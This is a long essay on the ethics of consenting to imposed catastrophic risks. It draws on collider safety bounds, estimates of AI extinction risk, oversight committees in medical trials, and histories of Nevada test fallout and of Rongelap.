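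Kent stresses that 2 in 100 million is an upper bound on the risk, not an estimate of it. The true risk could be zero, and he accepted that it was zero if current theory was right. But if a laboratory offers only the bound as reassurance, people should ask whether they would go ahead if the risk were that high. With six billion people alive, a risk that high amounts to 120 expected deaths, and Kent doubted that any government would have approved a physics experiment that was certain to kill 120 people. The panel's own bounds ran from 2 in 100 billion up to 1 in 100,000 on the most cautious assumptions, and the highest bound allows for 60,000 expected deaths.

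The physicists had also misread their own figures. Dar and his co-authors wrote that their bound made it safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. If the risk were at the bound, the chance of destroying the Earth in that time would be about 63%. An early version of the panel's report described a bound of roughly 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error".

After Kent complained, the panel removed the reassuring language. In the revised *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues declined to say what level of risk would be acceptable and based their case on physics. A disaster required several unlikely things to be true at once: strange matter had to be stable, small lumps of it had to survive and carry a negative charge, and the collider had to be able to make them. They also criticised the search for a bound that would hold in the worst case,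 because any bound fails if one assumes sufficiently bizarre physics. The lack of an unbreakable bound therefore shows little about the danger.

This is a good reply to anyone who demands a number that depends on no theory. Giving it also means conceding that the public was relying on the theorists' judgement and not on the Moon's survival. Kent's main complaint was that Brookhaven, as far as he knew, had not tried to seek approval again or publicise the change. He understood that the US government had authorised the experiments partly on the strength of the first version. In April 2003 the laboratory's website still sent readers to that version.

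The argument had another gap. If collisions could destroy planets, only people on surviving planets could observe the outcome, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out in 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years, and after correcting for it they still put the risk below one in a trillion per year. Ord and colleagues cite the episode as proof that experts can miss an important flaw in a physics safety case, but it also shows that the risk can still be tiny once the flaw is found. *Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks* (2008) adds that a later search at RHIC found no strangelet candidate.

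By contrast, the safety review that CERN's management commissioned for its Large Hadron Collider (LHC) gave no probability. In *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008), Ellis, Giudice and colleagues calculated that cosmic rays had already produced collisions equivalent to $10^{31}$ complete LHC programmes across the visible universe, and concluded that there was "no basis for any conceivable threat". One of them, Michelangelo Mangano, mentioned a probability below $10^{-40}$ in a talk, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). No human argument is reliable enough to justify that much confidence by itself, so the figure could only describe the risk assuming the argument was right.

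Mangano and Steven Giddings had a better answer to the formula in their technical paper, which gave three arguments. Microscopic black holes should evaporate at once. If they didn't, they should keep an electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have produced charged ones that stopped inside the Earth without harming it. If they were stable and neutral as well, any that could consume the Earth quickly would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. A mistake in the first argument would not invalidate the other two. Ord and colleagues admired this approach but thought somebody should also argue explicitly for the probability of disaster if the whole safety case was flawed. If society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC, and the chance of such a flaw was only 1 in 10,000, that probability would have to be below about 0.15%.

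### Taking the same risk repeatedly

In the collider debate, nobody had agreed beforehand how much risk was too much. The computer scientist Aaronson gives his own limit in *Why am I not terrified of AI?*. His "Faust parameter" is the probability of existential catastrophe he would accept in exchange for learning the answers to humanity's greatest questions, and he says it might be as high as 2%.

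Some readers mistook the 2% risk that Aaronson would accept for his estimate of the danger from AI. He then estimated the chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction, also at about 2%. He thought the chance of it playing a central part in saving humanity was similar or perhaps higher. So "Aaronson says 2%" could refer to the risk he would accept or the risk he expects. He also warned that any justification he gave might end in "made-up numbers".

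Because he hopes AI might save humanity, its risks have to be compared with those of the alternatives. If people face a serious risk of extinction without AI, we need to know how much AI would add to that risk or remove from it. That requires an estimate of the danger of holding back or going more slowly, as well as of going ahead. But it isn't acceptable to create a new danger just because others already exist. Some people at Brookhaven and CERN discussed an "asteroid test", under which an artificial risk of extinction is acceptable if it is smaller than the risk from asteroids. Kent replied that an industry that killed 10,000 people a year would get little sympathy for pointing out how many die of natural causes anyway.

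With eight billion people alive, a 2% chance of extinction amounts to 160 million expected deaths. Häggström calculates that even a one in a million chance comes to 8,000. He does not treat that as decisive, because philosophers and decision theorists disagree about multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous harms. He rejects the use of a Faust parameter as a limit for each new AI model. If 2% is acceptable for one release, it is presumably acceptable for the next, and for each competitor's releases, and after a few dozen of them humanity would more likely be extinct than alive. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in 35 releases is

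$$1-0.98^{35}\approx 0.51.$$

If each release carries an independent 2% risk of catastrophe, the total risk over 35 releases is about 51%, but other assumptions consistent with a 2% risk for the first release give lower totals. If there is a 2% chance that this kind of technology is bound to destroy us on its first release and a 98% chance that it is harmless, the total stays at 2%. If there is an even chance that every release carries a 4% risk or that none carries any, the first release again has a 2% risk, but the total over 35 is about 38%. A developer who publishes only "2%" for one model leaves out what people would need to tell which total applies. Later models may also be more capable and more dangerous than the first, in which case all three totals could be too low.

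Häggström's objection is strongest against companies that judge each release separately. Aaronson was describing a single gamble, in which we risk ruin once in exchange for the answers to our greatest questions. To keep the total risk from 35 independent releases within 2%, a regulator would have to limit each to about 1 in 1,700. Someone would also have to add up the risks across competing companies, none of which has much reason to count the others' risks against its own allowance. A Faust parameter expresses one person's willingness to gamble. Aaronson can accept a 2% risk for himself, but his acceptance does not authorise anyone to impose it on the other eight billion people.

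### What should come with the number

Despite this record, exposed people would be worse off if risk-imposers stopped publishing numbers. Kent could show that 2 in 100 million was less comforting than it sounded only because physicists had published a figure that he could multiply. Ellis and colleagues wrote that there was no conceivable threat, which gave critics no figure to test in this way. Sheldon Glashow and Richard Wilson, commenting on RHIC, wrote that the word "unlikely", however often repeated, isn't enough to calm fears of total disaster.

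Sometimes a rough figure is the only kind available. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the *Challenger* launch and argues that risk managers routinely must use imprecise and contested probabilities drawn from experts' judgement. Decision-makers cannot avoid them, because doing nothing is also a choice. Ord and colleagues acknowledge that very low probabilities can also be well founded. Lottery operators, for example, can rely on them because they completely understand the mechanism involved.

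A numerical estimate can also be checked against events. Shuttle flights eventually showed that the managers' figure was too low. Nobody could check a forecast of human extinction that way, but the same model may also predict lesser events that people can observe. For example, a plant's engineers might use a model that predicts one pump failure a year to estimate a one in a million chance of meltdown. If six pumps fail in the first year, residents have reason to distrust both figures.

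A single probability is therefore useful to people asked to accept a risk of catastrophe, provided it comes with at least four other things. The first is a range, which should reflect doubts about the argument as well as scatter in the data. Jaffe and colleagues' bounds differed by a factor of 500,000 depending on their assumptions about strangelets, and a reader who saw only the lowest would have badly misjudged how much was known.

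The risk-imposer must also explain its method well enough for an outside specialist to repeat the work. The explanation should specify the event, the period, the people in danger, the number of repetitions and the alternative the activity is compared with. Rasmussen's critics had trouble following his reasoning, which made his mistakes hard to find.

Third, dissenting estimates should appear next to the official one, including those of the risk-imposer's own staff. Estimates for AI vary widely. In March 2023, Astral Codex Ten (2023) listed figures from 2% to over 90% among people who all took the danger seriously. An average of these figures would look like a measurement and hide the disagreement. A reader who sees the full range can ask what the people at each end believe and give less weight to anyone who stands to profit.

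Finally, at least one estimate should come from somebody with no stake in the answer. Kent wanted experts from outside the experiment to join the debate well before the experiment began, and in his earlier *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* he wanted someone to play devil's advocate. Ord and colleagues suggest a blue team trying to assess the risk objectively and a red team trying to demonstrate a danger, with the teams taking turns to criticise each other.

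A second estimate adds less if it could share the first one's mistakes. If each of two safety arguments has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million. If a flaw in the first makes a flaw in the second 10% likely, the chance is 1 in 10,000. Kent noticed this problem at RHIC, where the evidence from the Moon relied on some theoretical assumptions and so could fail along with the theory. An outside expert who works only from data the company chose to share has a similar problem. She may catch errors in the company's arithmetic, but her estimate will also lack any result the company left out of its own.

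## Whether an intermediary's understanding can stand in for one's own

Few people would read a full account of a risk estimate even if the risk-imposer published one. Most depend on a trusted intermediary, a person or body that examines the evidence for exposed people who cannot. Intermediaries do different jobs, and people can easily assume that an intermediary who has done one job has also done the others.

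### Deciding, understanding and verifying

Suppose a factory plans to use a new nanomaterial, made of particles less than a ten-thousandth of a millimetre across, and a worker cannot judge the studies of its toxicity. A legislature can decide for her by limiting the dust in the air, much as a guardian decides for a child. Her union's toxicologist can understand the studies for her and tell her what they imply. An auditor can verify a claim, such as that the factory's published dust readings match what its instruments recorded.

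If the legislature acted fairly, the factory has collective authorisation to operate within the limit, but the worker herself has not agreed to breathe the dust. Legislators who saw only the factory's studies also know no more than the factory chose to show them. The toxicologist can help the worker understand the danger, or at least give her expert advice, but she must still decide whether the job is worth it, and the toxicologist cannot warn her about studies that nobody published. The auditor gives her a reason to believe the dust readings but may not know what the dust does to lungs.

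An intermediary often does several jobs at once. Ezekiel and Linda Emanuel distinguished four kinds of doctor-patient relationship, which *Informed Consent in Asymmetrical Relationships* (Spruit, van de Poel and Doorn, 2016) applies to technological risk. A paternalistic doctor decides and the patient assents. An informative doctor supplies the facts and leaves the choice to the patient, and an interpretive doctor also helps her work out what she values. A deliberative doctor discusses the treatment with her as something close to an equal, and she makes the final decision.

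Asveld cites a hospital study by Maartje Schermer in which many patients cared little about taking part in medical decisions. Leaving decisions to an expert is less worrying in medicine than elsewhere, because doctor and patient normally both want the patient to get well. People who argue about a technology, by contrast, often disagree about its purpose. Protesters against new mobile-phone antennas dismissed them as "games-antennas for addicted consumers", and a physicist who showed that the radiation was harmless would not have answered that complaint. So when an agency says it has approved a plant, residents need to know whether it checked the company's calculations or judged that the plant was worth the danger.

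### Two committees that protect research participants

Medical research has had intermediaries for decades. A research ethics committee, which Americans call an institutional review board, reviews a study before it starts and at intervals afterwards. Most American boards are at universities, according to *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO. Members judge whether the risks are reasonable given the likely benefits, and they can refuse approval or require investigators to tell participants more. The World Medical Association's 2024 Declaration of Helsinki says these committees need at least one member from the public and the authority to suspend ongoing research, as summarised in the American Medical Association's *Declaration of Helsinki Revision Process 2024* (2024).

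A data monitoring committee reviews a clinical trial's results as they come in. Advisers to the US National Institutes of Health proposed such committees in 1967 because they doubted that people running a trial could be objective about signs of trouble in it. The US Food and Drug Administration describes the present arrangement in *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), a draft revision of its 2006 guidance. The sponsor, often the company that makes the drug, generally appoints the members and pays them for their work, but they should have no other continuing financial tie to the sponsor or its direct competitors.

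The ethics committee usually learns only the total number of deaths in a trial, while the monitoring committee can see how many occurred in each group. For example, if 500 people take a new drug, 500 take a placebo, and 28 have died so far, the monitoring committee might see that 20 of the dead were taking the drug and 8 the placebo. If the drug made no difference to survival, a split at least that bad for the drug would occur about 2% of the time, so the members would have good reason to worry.

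But the monitoring committee can only recommend stopping the trial, and the sponsor decides. The ethics committee can stop the trial by withholding its approval, but it has not seen the split. It depends on investigators or sponsors, who must tell it about significant new information, including the monitoring committee's recommendations.

Keeping the interim results confidential makes sense because investigators who knew that a drug seemed to be working might treat or recruit patients differently, and because early results fluctuate. If statisticians test a useless drug at five evenly spaced points in a trial, and each test alone has a 5% chance of a false positive, they will get at least one false positive about 14% of the time. Statistical plans for stopping early have to correct for this. Committees usually require less evidence to stop for harm than for benefit, because continuing to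 give people a harmful drug is the worse mistake.

### What an intermediary needs

If exposed people are to rely on an intermediary in place of their own grasp of a risk, there is a case for five conditions:

1. They authorised it to act for them.
2. It owes them loyalty.
3. It sees the primary evidence.
4. It may publish findings that the risk-imposer dislikes.
5. Its warnings have an effect.

Participants in medical research rarely give **authorisation**, since they choose neither committee, but they can accept the arrangement by joining a trial after hearing how it works. Some commenters on the FDA's draft wanted more, and RAPS's *Industry advises practical fixes for new FDA guidance on data monitoring committees* lists patient representation among the subjects they raised.

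The hardest case is an emergency. In the Code of Federal Regulations, *Exception from informed consent requirements for emergency research* allows American researchers to enrol people with life-threatening conditions who cannot consent, provided that existing treatments are unproven or unsatisfactory and the trial might benefit the patients directly. Researchers must consult representatives of the local community, publish the plans and risks beforehand, and publish the results afterwards. They must also set up an independent data monitoring committee, which American drug rules require for no other kind of trial. If they cannot reach anyone legally entitled to decide for the patient, they must try, where feasible, to ask a relative whether they object to the patient taking part.

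Michigan State University's *HRPP Manual Section 6-9-E* says of this arrangement that "in essence the community 'consents'". The regulation's title more accurately calls it an exception. According to FDA's *Guidance for Institutional Review Boards, Clinical Investigators, and Sponsors*, the extra safeguards exist because these patients can neither consent nor refuse. A neighbour at a public meeting cannot authorise an injection for someone else. The meeting may well make the trial fairer, and it may expose a bad plan, but the patient cannot decide for herself until she wakes up and learns that she may leave the trial.

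Someone who only verifies a claim needs no authorisation. If a chemist tests a river on her own initiative and publishes the results, residents have evidence as good as if they had hired her. An intermediary does need their authorisation if it decides for them or chooses which facts they hear.

Loyalty also depends on the job. A doctor must act in the patient's interests and so must mention other treatments. Spruit and colleagues point out that nobody expects a manufacturer to tell customers that another company's product would suit them better. Like a doctor, a union toxicologist should tell members about a safer material even if the factory isn't offering it. Her position is awkward if strict dust limits would close the plant, because members who fear unemployment and members who fear lung disease want different things from her.

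An auditor loyal to the residents might exaggerate the danger, which would not help them decide. The auditor should be impartial and, above all, owe nothing to the company. The FDA advises sponsors against appointing people with strong views about a treatment to the committee that monitors its trial. It also warns against defining independence too rigidly, since the researchers who know most about a subject have usually worked with somebody in the trial. A company could abuse this flexibility, but an intermediary also needs to understand the subject to be useful.

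Access to the primary evidence and freedom to publish both mattered in a dispute over AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine. On 22 March 2021 the company announced that its American trial had found the vaccine 79% effective. Late that day the trial's monitoring board told the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, a federal research agency, that the figure might rest on outdated data. The agency made the warning public and urged the company to work with the board, according to CIDRAP's *Officials reexamining AstraZeneca COVID vaccine data*. ContagionLive's *NIAID, Review Board Challenges New AstraZeneca COVID-19 Vaccine Data* (2021) reports that the board put the efficacy at 69–74%, which implies roughly a quarter to a half more illness among vaccinated people than the company's figure did.

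The board could contradict the company because it had the newer data. Evaluators of AI models, such as the nonprofit METR, need the same kind of access. A legislature does not need to read the raw data itself, but someone it can trust must have read it.

The board took its complaint to an agency, which published it. Data monitoring committees (DMCs) normally report to the sponsor, and if they want no changes, the FDA accepts a report as short as "The DMC recommends that the trial continue as designed." A participant could not tell from that sentence whether the members were unanimous or came within one vote of stopping the trial. The FDA may ask for the committee's records once the trial is complete, and publishing more of them then would not harm the blinding.

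Publishing has drawbacks too. Anthony Fauci, who directed the agency, thought the vaccine was probably very good and worried that the episode would add to people's hesitancy. The board's warning was also imperfect, since the revised figure that the company had promised within 48 hours was 76%, above the board's range. Still, anyone deciding whether to be vaccinated was better off knowing about the disagreement than relying on a figure that the trial's own monitors rejected.

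A warning has an effect when it can still change what happens to the people it concerns, even if the intermediary has no veto. A monitoring committee can recommend that investigators tell current participants about a newly discovered risk and ask them to consent again. Participants who then leave have acted on the warning, even if the sponsor disagrees with it. The FDA recommends that sponsors send the agency every safety-related recommendation from these committees, which gives it a chance to act too. A company can also agree in advance to accept an intermediary's findings, as DuPont did with the C8 Science Panel, which studied the health of people who had drunk water contaminated by one of DuPont's plants.

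An adviser's warning is less useful to people who cannot leave. A family living beside a chemical plant may trust its adviser completely and read her warning the day she writes it, but still have to breathe the same air. To protect the family, the warning has to reach someone who can shut the plant, and if the harm is irreversible, it has to get there before the harm occurs.

### Who vouches for the intermediary

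Someone who cannot judge a company's toxicology cannot judge an auditor's either. If she needs the auditor for that reason, she also seems to need a second expert to vouch for the auditor, and a third to vouch for the second. Either this chain never ends or it ends with someone she simply believes, in which case she might as well have believed the company.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because the questions get easier along the chain. She may not know whether a dose of solvent damages the liver, but she can find out who appointed the auditor, who pays him, whether his contract lets him publish, and whether he has ever embarrassed a client. The chain can end with facts of this kind if they are public and somebody checks them.

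The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that inspectors visit few of the roughly 2,300 American medical research ethics boards under federal oversight. One of the two responsible agencies aims for three or four routine inspections a year. At that rate it would need more than 570 years to visit every board, although the other agency, the FDA, also inspects them. *The Problem*, a page by Penn Medicine, quotes GAO's conclusion that neither agency has assessed how effective the boards are. Inspections can show that a board followed the rules but not that it makes participants safer, so they leave the hardest part of the regress unanswered.

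Intermediaries can also check each other. If an engineer whom the residents hired and one whom the insurer hired both examine a dam, each can expose the other's mistakes, and neither needs a superior to vouch for her. As with two safety arguments, this is worth much less if they share the same mistakes. Suppose each misses 20% of serious faults. If their errors are independent, the share that both miss is

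$$0.2\times 0.2=0.04.$$

Now suppose both work from records that the dam's owner supplied, and that 19 of every 100 serious faults left no trace in those records. Each engineer misses all 19 and, through her own error, one of the other 81. Each still misses 20%, but the share that both miss is

$$0.19+0.81\times\left(\frac{1}{81}\right)^2\approx 0.19.$$

A much worse engineer who drilled into the dam herself instead of reading the records would help more than any number of additional engineers who read them. If she missed half of all faults, independently of the others, the share of faults that everybody missed would fall to 9.5%.

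If residents initially think there is a 10% chance of a serious fault, and engineers never raise false alarms, a clean report from one engineer lowers that chance to 2.2%. A second clean report based on the same records lowers it only to 2.1%, whereas one from an engineer whose errors were independent of the first's would lower it to 0.4%. The reports would look equally reassuring in either case, so residents need to know where each engineer got her evidence.

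Checkers can make the same errors for reasons other than shared records. They may have the same training or use the same method, or each may fear losing the next contract, as auditors may when paid by the company they audit. A few checkers may also do much of the checking. According to BioPharm International's *IRBs Need More Monitoring*, a small number of independent ethics boards now review nearly half of investigational research, so the 2,300 boards provide far fewer separate judgements than their number suggests.

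Several checkers can even make things worse if the risk-imposer needs the approval of only one. Suppose each of five ethics boards has an independent 20% chance of wrongly approving a dangerous study. A sponsor that can take the study from one board to the next until somebody says yes will succeed with probability

$$1-0.8^5\approx 0.67.$$

The emergency research rule partly guards against this. A board that refuses to approve a study must explain why in writing, and the sponsor must promptly send the explanation to the FDA and to every other board that it has asked, or will ask, to review the same study or a substantially equivalent one. The next board can still approve the study, but it will know about the refusal and the reasons for it. A stricter rule, under which a single refusal blocked a study, would stop more good studies. If ten boards each independently had a 5% chance of wrongly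 refusing a good study, about 40% of good studies would be blocked.

### Consenting to rely on someone else

Trial participants already rely on an intermediary without understanding the whole risk. A woman halfway through the imaginary drug trial would want to know that deaths were running at 20 to 8, but neither she nor her doctor is allowed to find out. Her consent still seems valid if she joined knowing that a committee would watch the results for her. She had good reason to accept the secrecy, because without it the trial might never establish whether the drug works.

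Manson and O'Neill's account, on which consent waives a particular norm, explains fairly well how a trial participant can consent without hearing about results that bear on her safety. She waives her ordinary claim to hear about them, and she may do so without knowing what they will be. But the waiver counts only if the investigators were honest with her about the arrangement. If they say that "an independent committee monitors your safety", most people will assume that the committee can stop the trial. If the sponsor can overrule the committee and the investigators leave that out, they have misled her about the protection she was getting in return for giving up the information.

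Faden and Beauchamp's requirement of substantial understanding is harder to meet. A defender of delegation can say that the person consenting substantially understands what she has authorised, which is a procedure that includes a committee. That seems right if the procedure has limits that she also understands. Suppose the factory worker tells her union's toxicologist to accept any new material whose chance of causing lasting injury is below 1 in 100,000 a year. She may not know what a nanomaterial is, but she knows how much danger she has agreed to. If she says only "whatever you think best", she has handed over the decision as well as the scientific assessment. And if she was thinking of skin rashes when she said it, she has not agreed to a material that might cause cancer, however small the risk. She needs at least a rough idea of the worst possible harm and of the highest probability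 of it that the toxicologist may accept.

Philosophers of relational autonomy deny that relying on others is in itself a failure of autonomy, because other people shape everyone's capacity to choose. Spruit and colleagues adopt John Christman's idea that a person remains autonomous if she can reflect adequately on her circumstances and embrace them. On this view, even obedience can be autonomous if she reflected on it and had a real alternative. A worker who considers who the toxicologist is and how she has advised others before following her advice has made her own choice, unless she would lose her job by refusing.

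Spruit and colleagues identify three features of a relationship that help or hinder this reflection: how far the exposed person depends on the risk-imposer, how close they are, and whether they share interests. Patients understand medical information better from a doctor they know and trust, but that closeness may also lead them to agree to things in order to keep the relationship. Employees may accept a danger out of loyalty to a firm where they have spent their working lives. Unions have made workers less dependent on employers, and campaign groups can inform consumers and sometimes investigate a risk jointly with a manufacturer. The argument compares idealised relationships and does not measure anyone's consent. Spruit and colleagues acknowledge this when they call for research into whether strength in one feature can make up for weakness in another.

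Their point about closeness applies to intermediaries too. A worker may follow the union's toxicologist because disagreeing would feel like betraying her colleagues. She relies on the toxicologist freely only if she can ask someone else and can later change her mind without suffering for it.

That freedom is hard to preserve when a whole town shares the danger. The town can vote to appoint an engineer, give her access to the dam and publish everything she writes, but a family that voted against her has an intermediary it did not choose and cannot replace. Her understanding can support the town's authorisation of the dam, but not the family's consent.

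## Case histories: nuclear fallout and PFOA in drinking water

People downwind of the Nevada atomic tests, the islanders of Rongelap in the Pacific, and households near a DuPont factory on the Ohio River all lived with a danger that someone else had created and studied. In each case, lawsuits or declassification eventually made the risk-imposer's own records public. Readers can now compare, date by date, what it knew with what it told the people exposed, and ask whether those people could have learned of the danger on their own and what they would have needed to consent.

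### Downwind of the Nevada tests

Between 1951 and 1962 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) set off more than a hundred atomic bombs in the open air in Nevada. The fallout usually drifted north and east, over ranches and small towns in Nevada, Utah and Arizona. Much of the evidence about what officials knew comes from *Allen v. United States* (Jenkins, 1984), the opinion of the federal judge who tried the residents' claims. The trial included 98 witnesses and about 1,700 exhibits, some newly declassified.

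Monitors from the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) distributed its booklet *Atomic Test Effects in the Nevada Test Site Region* (1955) through schools, post offices and motels. In the opening message, the test manager thanked residents for accepting the inconvenience or the risk "without fuss, without alarm, and without panic", although the AEC had never asked their permission or given them a chance to refuse. An appendix more accurately called the public's exposure "involuntary".

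The Atomic Energy Commission assured readers that the tests had hurt nobody outside the site. It said that monitors would tell them what to do if fallout came their way, and that "Your best action is not to be worried about fall-out." The appendix described radiation sickness and added that many badly injured survivors in Japan had apparently recovered well. It did not mention cancer or leukaemia, although Jenkins points out that some of those survivors were known well before 1955 to have developed leukaemia.

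An AEC committee had reviewed the first four series of tests in February 1954, a year before the booklet. It thought that doses within the guideline would almost certainly cause no significant injury. But it wrote that there was "no threshold to significant injury in this field", and listed eleven tests that had created a significant hazard. It concluded that the AEC had not adequately told people about the danger it expected them to accept. Managers at the site had several times considered warning people that fallout was likely, but had decided against it because people knew too little about radiation and might panic.

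On 19 May 1953 the AEC fired a 32-kiloton bomb named Harry at 5:05. The fallout reached St. George, Utah, at about 8:50, and the meter used by the radiation monitor there, Frank Butrico, soon went off the scale at 350 milliroentgens an hour. The AEC's limit for its own workers was 300 milliroentgens a week. Butrico telephoned for instructions and had to wait. The town's mayor arranged a radio warning, which probably went out at about 10:15. Butrico, whose hair was contaminated, showered several times that afternoon and threw away his clothes, which a safety official at the test site told him was a good idea. Neither man suggested that the people of St. George do the same. Butrico later testified that he should have thought of it, though he doubted that many residents would have heard the advice or followed it.

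After the Harry test, monitors chose not to collect some milk samples because sampling might alarm people. Cows that graze on fallout pass radioactive iodine into their milk, and the iodine concentrates in the thyroid glands of children who drink the milk. In 1962 an official of the US Public Health Service wrote that milk produced around Cedar City in May 1953 would have contained about as much radioactive iodine as milk near Windscale, the British reactor that caught fire in 1957. The British monitored milk for nearly two months after the fire, whereas the Atomic Energy Commission's monitors left within days of the last test in the 1953 series.

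In 1997 the National Cancer Institute published estimates of the iodine-131 doses that Americans across the country had received from the Nevada tests. Its scientists calculated that these doses would eventually cause about 49,000 thyroid cancers, with a range from 11,300 to 212,000, nearly all in people who were under 20 at the time of the tests. Most patients survive thyroid cancer. The range is wide partly because nobody had measured the doses, so researchers had to reconstruct them. The missing milk samples therefore still limit what anyone can know about the harm.

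In 1957 the AEC issued a longer booklet, the Atomic Energy Commission's *Atomic tests in Nevada* (1957), and distributed about 30,000 copies. That February a contractor at the test site had given its employees a safety manual. Jenkins compared the two:

| Subject | Booklet for residents | Manual for workers |
|---|---|---|
| Small doses | The body repairs the effects almost as fast as they occur | Nobody has proved that living tissue tolerates any dose, so keep exposure as small as possible |
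| Length of life | Some evidence of shortening, but little is known about how much | "It is becoming established" that whole-body exposure shortens life |
| Radioactive material inside the body | A short passage on strontium-90, which is "very low" in milk and meat | More serious than external radiation, because nobody can remove all of it |
| Washing | Wash if a monitor advises it | Wash skin for two to three minutes with soap, and clothes three times in hot water with detergent |

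The AEC set a stricter dose limit for the public than for its workers, 3.9 roentgens in a year instead of 3.9 in thirteen weeks. Its 1955 booklet described this as essentially a quarter of the workers' limit. But as Jenkins noticed, a series of tests seldom lasted longer than thirteen weeks, so the limits allowed a resident of St. George to receive as much radiation during the tests as a worker.

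Residents could check for fallout themselves to some extent, because many people in the region owned Geiger counters for uranium prospecting. In the 1955 booklet, the Atomic Energy Commission warned them that their counters might go "completely off-scale" in fallout that was far from hazardous, and advised readers not to let such reports bother them. The warning was accurate, because a prospector's counter read no higher than 20 milliroentgens an hour. But for the same reason, the counter could not distinguish such fallout from the level that had led Butrico to shower. Someone with a counter could detect fallout, but above that limit she needed the AEC to tell her how much there was.

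To consent, residents would have needed the dose readings for their own towns, an honest account of the long-term risks, and enough warning to go indoors or leave. Jenkins held that the government had wrongly denied them the opportunity to choose whether to leave or "voluntarily to stay". Leaving would have been expensive for a rancher. But much of the available protection was inexpensive, such as wearing a hat, bathing, and giving cows stored feed for a few days, and people could have used it without agreeing to the tests.

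### The sheep and the courts

Ranchers were the first to sue. Some 11,710 sheep were grazing north and east of the test site in the spring of 1953, when the AEC fired the two shots that dropped the most fallout on that area. That spring and summer, 1,420 ewes and 2,970 new lambs died. In January 1954 the AEC announced that radioactivity was not responsible. In *Bulloch v. United States* (1956), Judge Sherman Christensen of the U.S. District Court for the District of Utah held that the government could be liable for failing to warn the herders, but he ruled against the ranchers because nearly all the experts said that fallout had not killed the sheep.

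Congressional hearings in 1979 uncovered more documents, and the same judge reopened the case. Christensen (1982), in *Bulloch v. United States*, found that the government had committed a fraud on his court. From 1949, an AEC laboratory at Hanford, Washington, fed radioactive iodine to sheep. In one group, four of nine lambs were stillborn, and the other five weighed half as much as normal lambs. A government veterinarian who visited the Utah herds in June 1953 had described lambs born dead or at half their normal size. The AEC did not discuss the Hanford lambs at the trial. It relied on a statement from the scientist who had run the experiments, who said the Utah sheep showed no sign of the damage seen in the experimental ones. He later explained that he had been asked only about premature births. There were about 20 of those, while more than 2,300 lambs had died after a full-term pregnancy.

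Christensen also found that an army veterinarian working on the government's defence had pressed two colleagues who blamed radiation to change their view. He sent one of them a model retraction, which the colleague signed with small changes. When the ranchers then asked in writing whether any investigator disagreed with the official report, the government replied that it knew of no one "who now disagrees".

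Three years later an appeals court reversed the trial judge, with two judges dissenting. In *Bulloch v. United States*, Seth (1985) wrote for the majority that the ranchers had had the data all along. The official comparison cited the Hanford reports, the ranchers could question the scientists, and their lawyers knew that the veterinarians had changed their minds. The experts had reason to discount the evidence from the lambs because Hanford's ewes had developed damaged thyroids and Utah's had not. Every surviving witness denied that anyone had pressured him.

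Seth makes the stronger case on fraud on the court, which the law defines narrowly, and the thyroid evidence leaves real doubt about what killed the sheep. His account of what the ranchers could have learned is less convincing. According to Christensen, the full report on the lambs did not appear until 1957, the year after the trial. Seth also excused the government for not mentioning "hot spots", small areas of intense fallout, on the grounds that nobody knew of them until a test in 1957. But the AEC's radiation-safety staff had used the term in a 1952 report, and its committee used it again in 1954. They may have meant larger patches than the ranchers did, but officials clearly knew by then that fallout was uneven. A reference in a footnote can lead a toxicologist to a result he already suspects, but it is much less useful to a sheep rancher or his lawyer.

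Nearly 1,200 residents also sued, and Jenkins tried 24 of their claims as test cases. He found the AEC negligent in its monitoring and its warnings, but each plaintiff had to show that fallout had probably caused a particular cancer, and only nine won. They lost their awards when Logan (1987), in *Allen v. United States*, held that federal law protects the government from lawsuits over decisions that involve policy judgement, even when officials abuse their discretion, so its negligence was irrelevant. Logan thought it "probably correct" that the government could have made better plans, but no one had shown that staff at the site disobeyed a specific instruction to warn people.

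This rule gives a government agency a perverse incentive to leave warnings to its staff's judgement. Residents could have sued if the AEC had ordered its staff to publish every reading and the staff had failed to, but they could not sue over warnings the AEC had left to staff judgement. One judge, who agreed with the result reluctantly, complained that the old rule that "the king can do no wrong" still prevailed.

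Stranaham reports that before the trial a federal task force unanimously concluded that the tests had in all probability caused a small number of deaths or illnesses, and that the White House promptly disbanded the task force. In 1990 Congress apologised and offered \$50,000 to residents of certain counties who had developed certain cancers. They did not have to prove that fallout was the cause, a requirement that had defeated most of Jenkins's plaintiffs.

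### The return to Rongelap

On 1 March 1954 the Castle Bravo bomb, whose yield its designers had badly underestimated, covered the Pacific atoll of Rongelap with fallout. According to an opinion article in Common Dreams (2010), the Americans took more than two days to evacuate the islanders, many of whom suffered burns. The United States then moved 82 people to another atoll. A confidential Atomic Energy Commission staff paper, *Return of Rongelapese to Their Home Island*, records a public promise to take them home as soon as "health considerations permit".

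The Rongelap islanders went home in 1957. By then the AEC estimated that a year on Rongelap Island would expose a person to less than 0.5 roentgen of external radiation, the maximum permitted for the general population. It had not adequately estimated the dose from food, which mattered a great deal because the islanders lived on local fish and coconuts. Officials told them to stay off the atoll's northern islands and not to gather coconut crabs there.

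Common Dreams claims that AEC scientists knew the doses would significantly exceed what the agency allowed for American citizens, and that they sent the islanders back largely to study them. The external dose estimate does not support the first claim, but the claim cannot be ruled out without an adequate estimate of the dose from food.

The medical follow-up raised a separate problem because the islanders were also research subjects. Brookhaven National Laboratory examined them every year on the AEC's behalf. In March 1958 the atoll had 81 residents who had been exposed in 1954 and about 100 who had not, so the two groups could be compared. Brookhaven's doctors wrote that Rongelap was safe to live on but more radioactive than other inhabited places, and that its residents would provide very valuable data. Thyroid nodules began to appear in 1963, mostly in those who had been children when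 the bomb went off.

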